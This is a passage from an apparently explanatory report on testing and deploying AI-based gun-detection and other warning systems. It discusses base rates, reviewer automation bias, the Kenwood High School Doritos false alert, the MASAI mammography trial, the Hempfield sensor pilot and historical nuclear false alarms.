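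Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed the explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They found that in many of the misses, people noticed the target but had already pressed the "nothing there" button out of habit. Volunteers who could correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. An alarm system should therefore let reviewers reverse a decision, a feature that costs little to add.

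Slips of this kind probably do not explain the results with experienced radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. A reviewer can therefore perform much better in a test with many real events than at work.

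### Too much trust and too little

Reviewers who see a computer's verdict may adopt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

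Automation bias can also make people miss events that trigger no alarm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students watch instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that usually announced important events. When the aid failed to announce one, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Staff at a school that installs gun detection could become less vigilant in the same way.

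Frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond, an effect often called alarm fatigue. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory task in which the share of true alarms varied between 25% and 75%. About 90% of the participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If guards did this when only 1% of alarms were true, and had no other way to tell alarms apart, they would respond to one real gun in a hundred. Attaching a picture to each alarm should help, because guards can then judge each case separately.

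*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested how people combine a computer's advice with what they know about base rates. Its 46 participants in Britain, most without medical expertise, each read 120 lists of symptoms and decided whether the patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. After each decision, participants saw advice from one of two AI models and could change their answer. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, while about 90% of the other's training cases were dengue. The researchers chose examples so that each model was right exactly half of the time.

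Before they saw any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they did not ignore the base rate entirely. Advice from the unbalanced model roughly doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, relative to the effect of the balanced model's advice. The longer they used the unbalanced model, the more often they chose dengue before seeing its advice. A reviewer who sees hundreds of false gun alerts might likewise become more likely to see guns in images, but this part of the analysis was exploratory and the task involved no pictures.

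The experiment also measured how often participants switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer. They did so 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. von Felten and colleagues interpret the lower rate as distrust of a model whose bias participants had noticed. The choice of cases could also explain it. They came from an artificial data set with equal numbers of each disease, so "dengue" was often the correct answer, although participants had just read that it almost never occurs. Anyone who reasonably doubted a dengue diagnosis for that reason would have been counted as wrongly rejecting good advice.

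### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students sat outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, waiting for a ride home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating a bag of Doritos. A security camera filmed him, and the gun-detection software Omnilert mistook what he was holding for a firearm. According to the students' lawsuit, the software's stated probability of a gun was 90% (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*, Newsweek).

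The district had installed Omnilert in all its schools by spring 2024, and the software's alerts went through two human checks. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the staff "verified and forwarded" the image because it closely resembled a gun in someone's hand. The staff also sent the district a short video.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of the events that followed:

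| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

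According to the complaint summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars and eight officers came, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered the four students, all Black, to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the video from a text message on a phone and enlarged the image, and enlarging it could hide the cancellation message. They noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

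The district said principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because the district provided no attendance records. The district itself may also have been unclear about the procedure. Its spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that principals should contact central security staff.

At Kenwood, the software and Omnilert's staff made the same mistake about the same image. The company blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that most people would still see a gun. Allen said the image, which police had shown him, looked like a bag of chips. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the frame that the software misclassified is a weak second check. Video, another camera or a call to someone at the school can provide information missing from the frame.

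The district's reviewers caught the mistake, but their decision did not bind the other recipients. When any one of several people can call the police, adding recipients increases the number of needless calls. If each of 15 people has a 1% chance of wrongly acting on a false alert, there is a 14% chance that at least one will.

The district argues that its procedure was sound because trained staff decide whether to call the police, and others receive alerts only "for awareness purposes". The company called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed, according to The Baltimore Sun (2025). The police said their officers had acted proportionately on the information they had. These defences are reasonable for the two minutes before the cancellation but weaker for the next 17 minutes, because the design of the messages and the list of recipients were also part of the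 warning system.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, viewing the alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training school and police staff twice a year. The inspector general also warned that the district loses control of notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators.

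The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software examines objects and does not consider race or gender. That reason is not enough without false-positive rates for each group, which can differ even if the software never uses race as an input. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part, and he also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. No test of the software could answer that question.

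On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) alleges that Omnilert's staff, the principal and the police all missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun. The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the committee's *Omnilert*. No court has ruled on these claims.

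### What "99% false" would mean

Citing the inspector general's report, the lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the district were false positives. Matthews points out that the report's findings were more specific. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required someone to notify the police.

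An alert that did not require the police was not necessarily a recognition error. Some of the forwarded alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. A student's realistic toy pistol, for example, may warrant an alert even if staff can reasonably handle it by calling the student's parents.

Suppose that the software flags 100,000 objects and the monitors forward 4,000 of these alerts. Of the forwarded alerts, 40 require the police, 400 are realistic replicas and 3,560 are harmless objects such as umbrellas. Then 99% of forwarded alerts do not need the police, but only 89%, the harmless objects, are recognition errors. If everything the monitors discarded was also harmless, 99.6% of the software's original flags are errors. The lawsuit's 99% is a share of alerts, not a false-positive rate. Even as a share of alerts, it could overstate recognition errors among those that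 reached the district and understate them among the software's original flags.

The monitors' 96% discard rate also limits how much they can have contributed. If nearly all of the software's flags were false and the monitors never discarded a real gun, they raised the odds of a real gun about 25-fold. The district's own review then added further evidence. The hypothetical school network in the previous section needed a 370-fold increase before calling the police, so one set of monitors who pass 4% of flags would not be enough for it.

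The same problem of definition makes districts hard to compare. The security director of Charles County, also in Maryland, told The Baltimore Banner that the district had had no false positives with Omnilert. The director also described sending principals pictures of students the software had flagged, and contacting parents when the object was a toy gun. Another district might count those alerts as false. A more useful difference from Baltimore County is that Charles County's alerts go only to the security team.

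### The shooting at Antioch High School

In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student and then himself in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. The school had Omnilert's gun detection software, but it gave no alert before the shooting. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026. According to NewsChannel 5, the complaint quotes Omnilert's claim that its product could detect firearms "before a shot is fired". It argues that the company did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, distance, lighting and the visibility of the weapon.

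WPLN News reports that the school district said the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert denies any malfunction. Its chief executive told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible, so the software had not failed to recognise a gun. A court has yet to decide the case.

Whether the software "missed" this gun depends on the decision unit. Antioch counts as a miss if sensitivity is the share of guns carried into the school that set off an alarm in time, but not if it is the share of guns detected when a camera has a clear view. Parents will usually assume the first meaning, while a vendor's test will usually measure the second. If half of all attackers keep their gun out of view until they shoot, software that recognises 95% of visible guns will give early warning of fewer than half the attacks.

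Human confirmation could not have helped at Antioch, because Omnilert's reviewers examine only what the software flags. To reduce misses, a school needs more cameras, another kind of sensor or people who can raise an alarm themselves.

### Testing the people and the messages

A tester should measure the reviewers' error rates as carefully as the software's. Suppose the school network's reviewers confirm 90% of the real guns they see. To raise the odds that an alarm is real 370-fold, they could wrongly confirm only about 1 in 410 false alarms. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 1,200 independent false alarms with no wrong confirmations to show this, or four months of the network's alarms.

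To measure how many real guns the reviewers reject, the tester can insert pictures of staged guns among the ordinary alarms. The system must intercept any test picture the reviewers confirm before it reaches the police. If they confirm all 59 pictures in a varied set, their sensitivity is probably above 95%. The tester should spread the pictures over a long period, because reviewers find more guns when guns are common. Even if the 59 pictures were spread over a year with 3,700 false alarms, guns would make up 1.6% of the alarms instead of 0.03%, so the test would still somewhat overestimate the reviewers' sensitivity.

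Testers can check for automation bias by showing the software's confidence percentage to some reviewers, hiding it from others, and comparing the two groups' error rates on the same pictures. If seeing the percentage makes reviewers accept more false alarms, the operator can hide it until reviewers have recorded their own judgement.

Testers should also time each decision, from when an object appears on camera to when someone confirms or cancels the alarm. They should include evenings, weekends and staff holidays, and report the slowest tenth of decisions separately because an average can hide long delays. Baltimore County's reviewers took two minutes at seven in the evening, which was quick enough to stop a needless police call but might be too slow to prevent a shooting.

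Finally, the tester should send a marked test alert, cancel it and ask every recipient whether it is still active. If each recipient has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, the chance that all of them notice is 86% with three recipients but only 46% with 15. The tester should repeat this on phones with the picture enlarged, and with a screenshot that one recipient forwards to another. The Kenwood principal sent such a screenshot to the school's police officer, according to the lawsuit, and a screenshot cannot update after a cancellation. Police dispatchers therefore need a way to check whether an alert is still active before they send armed officers, and the test should include a call to them.

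## Running a field trial, deciding and monitoring

A laboratory test cannot show how a warning system will perform at a particular site or how staff will respond to its alarms. An operator can find out by running a field trial in stages, letting alarms trigger more serious responses only after the system passes each stage. The operator should decide before each stage which result would stop the trial, because people who have paid for a system tend to excuse its mistakes.

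### Five stages

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that should stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bench test | Error rates in the conditions tested | Performance at the site | The test fails to establish the required error rates |
| Silent trial on live data | False-alarm frequency at the site | How staff respond to alarms | More false alarms than the staff could check |
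| Limited use with a reversible response | Speed and accuracy of the reviewers | Whether the system prevents harm | Reviewers confirm too many false alarms, or someone bypasses them |
| Comparative trial | Whether outcomes are better with the system than without it | Effects on very rare events, at other sites or with later software | More harm with the system, or too little benefit for its cost |
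| Full use with monitoring | Changes over time | What would have happened without the system | Error rates exceed the agreed limits |

In a silent trial, the system runs on live data and records its alarms, but nobody acts on them. Reviewers later check each alarm against the video. The trial should cover every season and event that the tester listed as a risk, which usually takes most of a year. The school also needs a rule for responding if the system flags a real gun. For example, one reviewer could check alarms as they arrive and call for help only if the weapon is unmistakable.

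The software has to stay the same throughout the trial. If the developer keeps retraining it on the trial's data, the product may improve, but nobody learns the error rate of any one version.

An operator can safely end a silent trial early if the system is clearly failing. Suppose the limit is one false alarm a week and the system raises eight in the first week. A system that just met the limit would raise eight or more only about once in 100,000 weeks. Ending early because of a good result is not safe, since a few quiet weeks may be luck.

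In the next stage, limited use, staff respond to alerts only in ways they can undo within minutes, such as looking at a picture or walking down a corridor. A false alert at Kenwood High School ended with students in handcuffs because it also reached people outside the team that cancelled it. Alerts should therefore go only to a few trained people who have agreed not to call the police based on an alert alone.

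### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is a good model for the comparative stage. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, software first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

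Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, even in characteristics that nobody measured. If a hospital compared this year's results with AI to last year's without it, new machines or different staff could explain the change.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 to 24 months, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Interval cancers are often more aggressive than those found at screening. An estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram.

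The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the raw counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
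| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so with AI it was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. The increase from 73.8% in the control group was statistically significant, while the false-positive rates were nearly equal. By a rough calculation, 30% of the women with a positive result in the AI group had cancer, compared with 25% in the control group.

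The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 41% of the time.

Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to test only whether screening with AI was not much worse. Their protocol allowed an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than in the control group. The top of the confidence interval was 18%, just inside that limit, so the trial achieved its aim. It would have needed about 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12%.

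The AI group also had fewer aggressive interval cancers, 43 compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues report this comparison only descriptively, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than 10% of the time.

### Why outcomes mattered more than a benchmark

The developers had trained and tested the software on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, but that work could not show what would happen when radiologists used the software and only one of them read most scans. Interim results from the trial had already shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. To find out whether more cancers would be missed, the researchers still had to follow the women for two years.

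The follow-up also revealed a weakness in the sensitivity figures. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than the control group's radiologists did, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared over the next two years. The AI group therefore had 65 more known cancers in total, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Some of the extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms later, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have harmed the women. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity without reducing the number of interval cancers within two years.

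Interval cancers are only a proxy measure for deaths, which take longer to count. The trial also covered only one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not record ethnicity. Its most recent screening scans were three years old when the results appeared, so a hospital that buys the software today may get a version that the trial did not test.

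A comparative trial of school gun detection would be harder. The K-12 School Shooting Database counted 336 incidents in the United States in 2024 (Reese, 2025, *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*). The country has about 100,000 public schools, so the average school would have an incident about once every 300 years. To have an 80% chance of showing that a system halves the number of incidents, researchers would need about 3,000 schools with it and 3,000 without it for five years.

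A single district can still compare more common outcomes, such as weapons found, innocent students searched, needless police calls and response times. If it plans to install a system in 40 schools over two years, it can choose the order at random and use the schools still waiting as the control group, at little extra cost.

### The weapon sensor at Hempfield

In December 2025, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania installed a weapon sensor called Wi-AI at five doorways. Its maker, CurvePoint, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. The system sends Wi-Fi signals across an entrance and measures how people and the things they carry change the signals. Software then looks for patterns that suggest a gun in a bag or under a coat.

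CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, put the system's accuracy at 95% and its false-positive rate at about 4%. He told Reese that both figures came from laboratory tests, and acknowledged that in a real school the system might encounter weapons or hiding methods it had not been trained on. The company planned to test the system in 15 school districts until about April 2026.

The school never put the sensor into service. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the sensor confused binders, metal water bottles and battery packs with weapons. Superintendent Mark Holtzman said of its accuracy, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." Smith blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency" and described the school as a test site rather than an operational deployment. The district will get its money back and says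 it is open to testing the technology again.

The school still uses its OpenGate walk-through detectors. According to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems to all 5 elementary schools* (2026), the district is spending $121,000 from a federal grant to install them in its elementary schools.

This trial was successful in one respect, because the system failed before anyone relied on it. In StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*, Smith also described a sensible arrangement in which the company and each school agreed on acceptance criteria, and the school could withdraw if the system did not meet them. But no one had independently audited the system, and Smith proposed to discuss an audit only after the system had gone into use.

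The advertised error rates would have been inadequate even if the sensor had achieved them at the school. The superintendent of Chartiers Valley, another Pittsburgh-area district in the pilot, told Reese that about 1,000 students typically enter a high school within 20 to 25 minutes. A false-positive rate of 4% would mean 40 false alarms each morning, or about one every 30 seconds. If "95% accuracy" means that the sensor detects 95% of guns, its likelihood ratio is about 24. At that ratio, if one student in 10,000 carried a gun, about one alarm in 420 would be real.

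"95% accuracy" could also mean that 95% of all judgements are correct. Almost every student is unarmed, so this accuracy nearly equals one minus the false-positive rate. Holtzman's remark would then imply well over 50 false alarms per 1,000 students. Without a definition, nobody outside the trial can tell which error rate the school found disappointing.

A criterion written beforehand would have specified:

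- the event and the decision unit, such as one person with a working handgun or rifle passing one door
- separate limits for sensitivity and the false-positive rate, each with a confidence interval
- the objects and conditions to test, including laptops, metal bottles, wet coats and crowded doorways
- the software version, the number of staged guns and the person who counts the results
- the date of the decision and what happens if the system fails.

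The school should base its false-positive limit on the number of needless searches it can handle. If the staff can search two innocent students each morning, the limit for 1,000 students is 0.2%, a twentieth of the rate CurvePoint advertised.

The pilot also mixed testing with training. The system was to collect data and train at Hempfield for 30 to 60 days, according to CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*. That is a reasonable way to develop a product, but the school then needs a separate silent trial of the finished version.

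### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, test each system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance, keep automatic logs, and monitor the system after sale. The Act does not set a maximum false-positive rate.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including face recognition at a distance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A camera system that detects guns without identifying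 people may fall outside the high-risk list, and the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

Face recognition has more detailed testing standards. ISO/IEC 19795, an international series on biometric testing, distinguishes tests on stored data, tests with volunteers in a simulated setting, and tests with real users at a working site. One part covers differences between demographic groups. Another standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers attempts to fool the sensor, for example with a mask. These standards specify how to measure and report errors, but the buyer still has to decide which error rates are acceptable.

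Medical rules come closest to the five stages. European law requires makers of medical devices to evaluate clinical evidence before sale and to keep collecting it afterwards. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI devices submit a plan for future changes, including how they will test each one. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. Under CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for clinical trials, researchers should name the software version and describe any analysis of its errors.

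American schools have less protection when they buy weapon detectors. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, reached a settlement with Evolv, a maker of walk-through scanners, over its claims about how well they work. Education Week (2026) reports that 65 school districts got the chance to leave their contracts early. The lawsuit over the Kenwood alert could also help decide whether vendors are liable for false alarms (Eberhart, 2026). Both remedies come only after a school has bought the system.

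### Maryland's study of weapon detection

To collect the evidence for its schools, the Maryland General Assembly passed *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), a law ordering the Maryland Center for School Safety to conduct a two-year study. The center surveyed all 24 school districts for its interim report of the same title (2025).

Fifteen districts used nothing beyond handheld metal detectors, mainly because of the cost of equipment and staff. Four used AI to analyse camera video, and another six were considering it. The software cost $100 to $300 per camera per year. Walk-through detectors with AI cost about $100,000 each and needed at least two staff members per lane. The report advises that a person check every alert, whatever the technology. Operators had received between one hour and one day of initial training.

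Seven districts told the agency the systems had made schools safer, and some described a strong deterrent effect. But without a comparison group, a district cannot tell whether fewer weapons came in because of the detector or for some other reason. National studies cited in the report found no consistent reduction in threats, fights or victimisation. The agency concluded that no definitive research shows these systems reduce incidents.

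The interim report gives no error rates. The final report, which the law required by 1 December 2026, was to include formal evaluations of how well the technologies work, but it does not appear to be public yet. State law also keeps information about individual schools and districts confidential, so even a thorough final report may not show buyers how error rates vary between sites.

### An acceptance record

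A buyer can put the whole decision on one page. The example below uses an invented high school with 50 cameras. The software checks the image from each camera once a minute, and a trained reviewer sees every alarm. The school filled in the event, the limits and the stop rule before the trial and added the results afterwards. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
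| Event | A real gun or realistic replica, visible to a careful viewer; holstered police pistols do not count |
| Decision unit | One minute of video from one camera |
| Software | Version 4.2, unchanged throughout the trial |
| Base rate | One gun minute in 300 years, or 1 in 7.9 billion |
| Source of base rate | National incident counts; could be wrong by a factor of ten |
| False alarms in a one-year silent trial | 24 (15 to 36), or 0.9 per million minutes |
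| False alarms per million minutes, by condition | Normal light 0.9 (0.5 to 1.5); infrared at night 0.7 (0.3 to 1.4); fog 5.7 (1.2 to 17) |
| Sensitivity to staged guns | 108 of 120, or 90% (83% to 95%) |
| Sensitivity by condition | Normal light 76 of 80; infrared 32 of 40; fog not tested |
| Costs | The school accepts 100,000 needless checks, about 830 staff hours, to find one gun |
| Threshold | 0.80, fixed before the trial; about 8,000 false alarms per gun detected |
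| Reviewers' false confirmations | 1 of 1,200 false alarms from other schools (at most 0.46%) |
| Reviewers' sensitivity | 57 of 60 staged pictures, or 95% (86% to 99%) |
| Reviewers' speed | Half within 25 seconds; slowest tenth over 70 seconds |
| Largest tolerable false-alarm frequency | 52 needless checks a year; one needless police call in five years |
| Stop rule | Return to silent running after seven false alarms in four weeks, any needless police call, four misses in ten staged tests, or an untested update |
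| Decision | Limited use for one year; no automatic call to the police |

The school passes its own test for needless checks, because even the top of the interval, 36 a year, is below the limit of 52. With 36 needless checks a year and the reviewers' highest plausible error rate, the school would make about one needless police call every six years. The threshold remains acceptable even if guns are ten times rarer than the school estimated, because there would then be 80,000 false alarms per gun, which is still within the limit of 100,000.

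The system also missed a fifth of the staged guns at night, and nobody knows how it performs in fog. The school can arrange more tests or tell staff not to rely on the system in those conditions. The measured sensitivity covers only visible guns, and, as at Antioch, a gun in a backpack would not set off the alarm.

The stop rule for false alarms has to allow for chance. At the trial's average rate, seven or more false alarms in four weeks would occur by chance about once in 25 years. If the true rate quadrupled, the rule would detect it in about 60% of four-week periods. A stricter rule would detect problems sooner but also suspend a healthy system more often.

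### Monitoring after deployment

Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, told ecancer that hospitals should introduce AI with continuous monitoring, because its effects may differ between regions and change over time. Any image-based alarm needs similar monitoring. For each alarm, the operator should log the picture, score, threshold, software version, camera and time, then record what each reviewer decided and what turned out to be true. A monthly count of alarms by camera will often reveal a local cause, such as a new sign or a dirty lens.

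Like the police's counts of alerts, the alarm log does not record misses. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* reports that systems installed in Nashville's schools after the Antioch shooting had detected at least six guns by March 2026. That count is evidence that such systems can find guns, but nobody can calculate their sensitivity from it.

Reviewers can find misses by checking a random sample of cases without alarms, but this works poorly for rare events. Suppose a hospital's software clears 100,000 scans, and doctors recheck 2,000 of them and find one missed tumour. The best estimate is 50 misses in total, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 280.

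It is more efficient to recheck all the scans that scored just below the threshold and only a sample of the rest. If the 1,000 highest-scoring cleared scans contain 20 missed tumours and a random 2,000 of the others contain none, the upper limit on missed tumours among the others is about 150. The doctors would have examined 3,000 scans and found 20 patients who need treatment.

For guns in a school, even this method will usually find nothing. The school can start from events it learns about in other ways, such as a confiscated pistol or a tip from a student, and check past footage to see whether a camera had a clear view. It should also repeat the staged tests every few months, at times the reviewers cannot predict, and inform the police beforehand.

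An update can change the error rates without visibly changing the product. Before installing one, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine the cases where they disagree. Suppose the new version flags 12 harmless minutes that the old one passed, and passes 3 that the old one flagged. If the two versions had the same false-alarm rate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the update has probably made false alarms more common. The operator needs to make the same comparison for staged guns.

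If the new version passes, it should run silently beside the old one for a few weeks before replacing it. A new camera, a changed threshold or a different video format requires the same tests. The developer must not train on the comparison recordings, and the operator should add new ones each year so that the set still matches conditions at the site.

These checks depend on the contract, which should require the vendor to announce every update, let the operator postpone it, and supply the raw scores as well as the alarms. The operator also needs to name someone who can return the system to silent running without first asking the vendor or the official who bought it.

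## Nuclear attack warning as the hardest case

A missile warning system has the same basic parts as a school's gun detector: sensors, software that scores their data, a threshold, and people who check the alarms. But nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so operators have no real attacks from which to estimate the base rate or the system's sensitivity. If leaders mistook a false alarm for an attack, their response could start a nuclear war.

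### From launch to warning

The American system is the best documented. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and software compares it with the heat signatures of known missiles. Once the missile rises above the horizon, ground radars track it and calculate where it will land. Engineers call this combination dual phenomenology. The two kinds of sensor measure different physical effects, so a natural event should seldom trigger false detections in both. Staff at NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, then judge whether North America is under attack.

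An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) explains that planners reserve five of those minutes for launching a counterstrike, leaving the other 25 for detection, assessment, informing the president and the president's decision. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) says that some missiles could arrive in as little as eight minutes. The same five-minute launch sequence would leave three minutes for everything else.

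### Thousands of detections, no attacks

After several false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system and published unusually detailed counts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of emergency conference between command posts, each with more senior people than the last.

| Conference | Participants | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
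|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 |

Duty officers held about seven routine conferences a day, either because a sensor had detected a physical event or because someone had moved or adjusted a sensor. They discussed a possible threat about twice a week. No missile attack conference had ever taken place.

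Each of the four threat assessments had a different cause. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. In November simulated data entered NORAD's live computers. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four real missiles in a submarine exercise, and one had an unusual predicted impact area. In June a computer chip failed.

The March case shows why the event needs a careful definition. The system was right if the event is "a missile launch", but gave a false alarm if it is "an attack on North America". Such cases were common. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that duty officers conferred on 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year and quickly dismissed most of them (Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*).

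### What caused the best-known false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a massive Soviet attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* both say someone mistakenly loaded a realistic training tape. The U.S. Space Force instead describes a scheduled test of new software, with simulated launches on a backup system. In either case, simulated missiles reached the live displays. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite data, contacted the radar sites, and found no sign of an attack. The president's emergency command plane had already taken off without him. NORAD's investigation took four months to establish the cause.

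The alarms of 1980 came from a device that sent NORAD's results to other command posts. To check that the lines worked, it constantly transmitted a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some zeros with twos. On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles, then 200, and later 2,020. In less than two minutes the command ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, and the alert lasted about half an hour, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

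Officers doubted the warning from the start. The displays connected directly to the sensors showed no missiles, and different command posts received different numbers. Technicians then installed a software change to catch the fault if it returned, but the change missed it on 6 June, and crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data. Congress's auditors at GAO later said the forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are partly about different things. Nobody took an irreversible step, but the incidents showed that one cheap chip could send bomber crews to their aircraft and a command plane into the air. GAO put the price of the chip at 46 cents and the cost of fixing it and the testing problems at over $16 million.

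On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles and gave the warning its highest level of certainty. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, nevertheless reported a false alarm. He later explained, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently produced a signal like that of a rocket engine.

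On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was a scientific rocket for studying the northern lights, but its flight initially resembled that of a missile launched from a submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to authorise a nuclear launch, and stood down once the rocket's path was clearly harmless.

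Better image recognition might have prevented the 1983 false alarm, but not the one in 1980, when the sensors worked and the fault occurred later in the warning system. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a rocket, but the letter announcing its launch had not reached the radar operators.

### The base rate of attack

To judge whether an alarm is real, leaders need an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm. This base rate is a judgement, because the historical record gives only a loose upper limit. Intercontinental missiles entered service in about 1959, and by the rule of three, 67 years without a nuclear missile attack put the limit at about 4.5% a year. That calculation also assumes a constant risk, although the risk was clearly higher in October 1962 than in most other months.

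If the system detects every attack, Bayes' rule becomes

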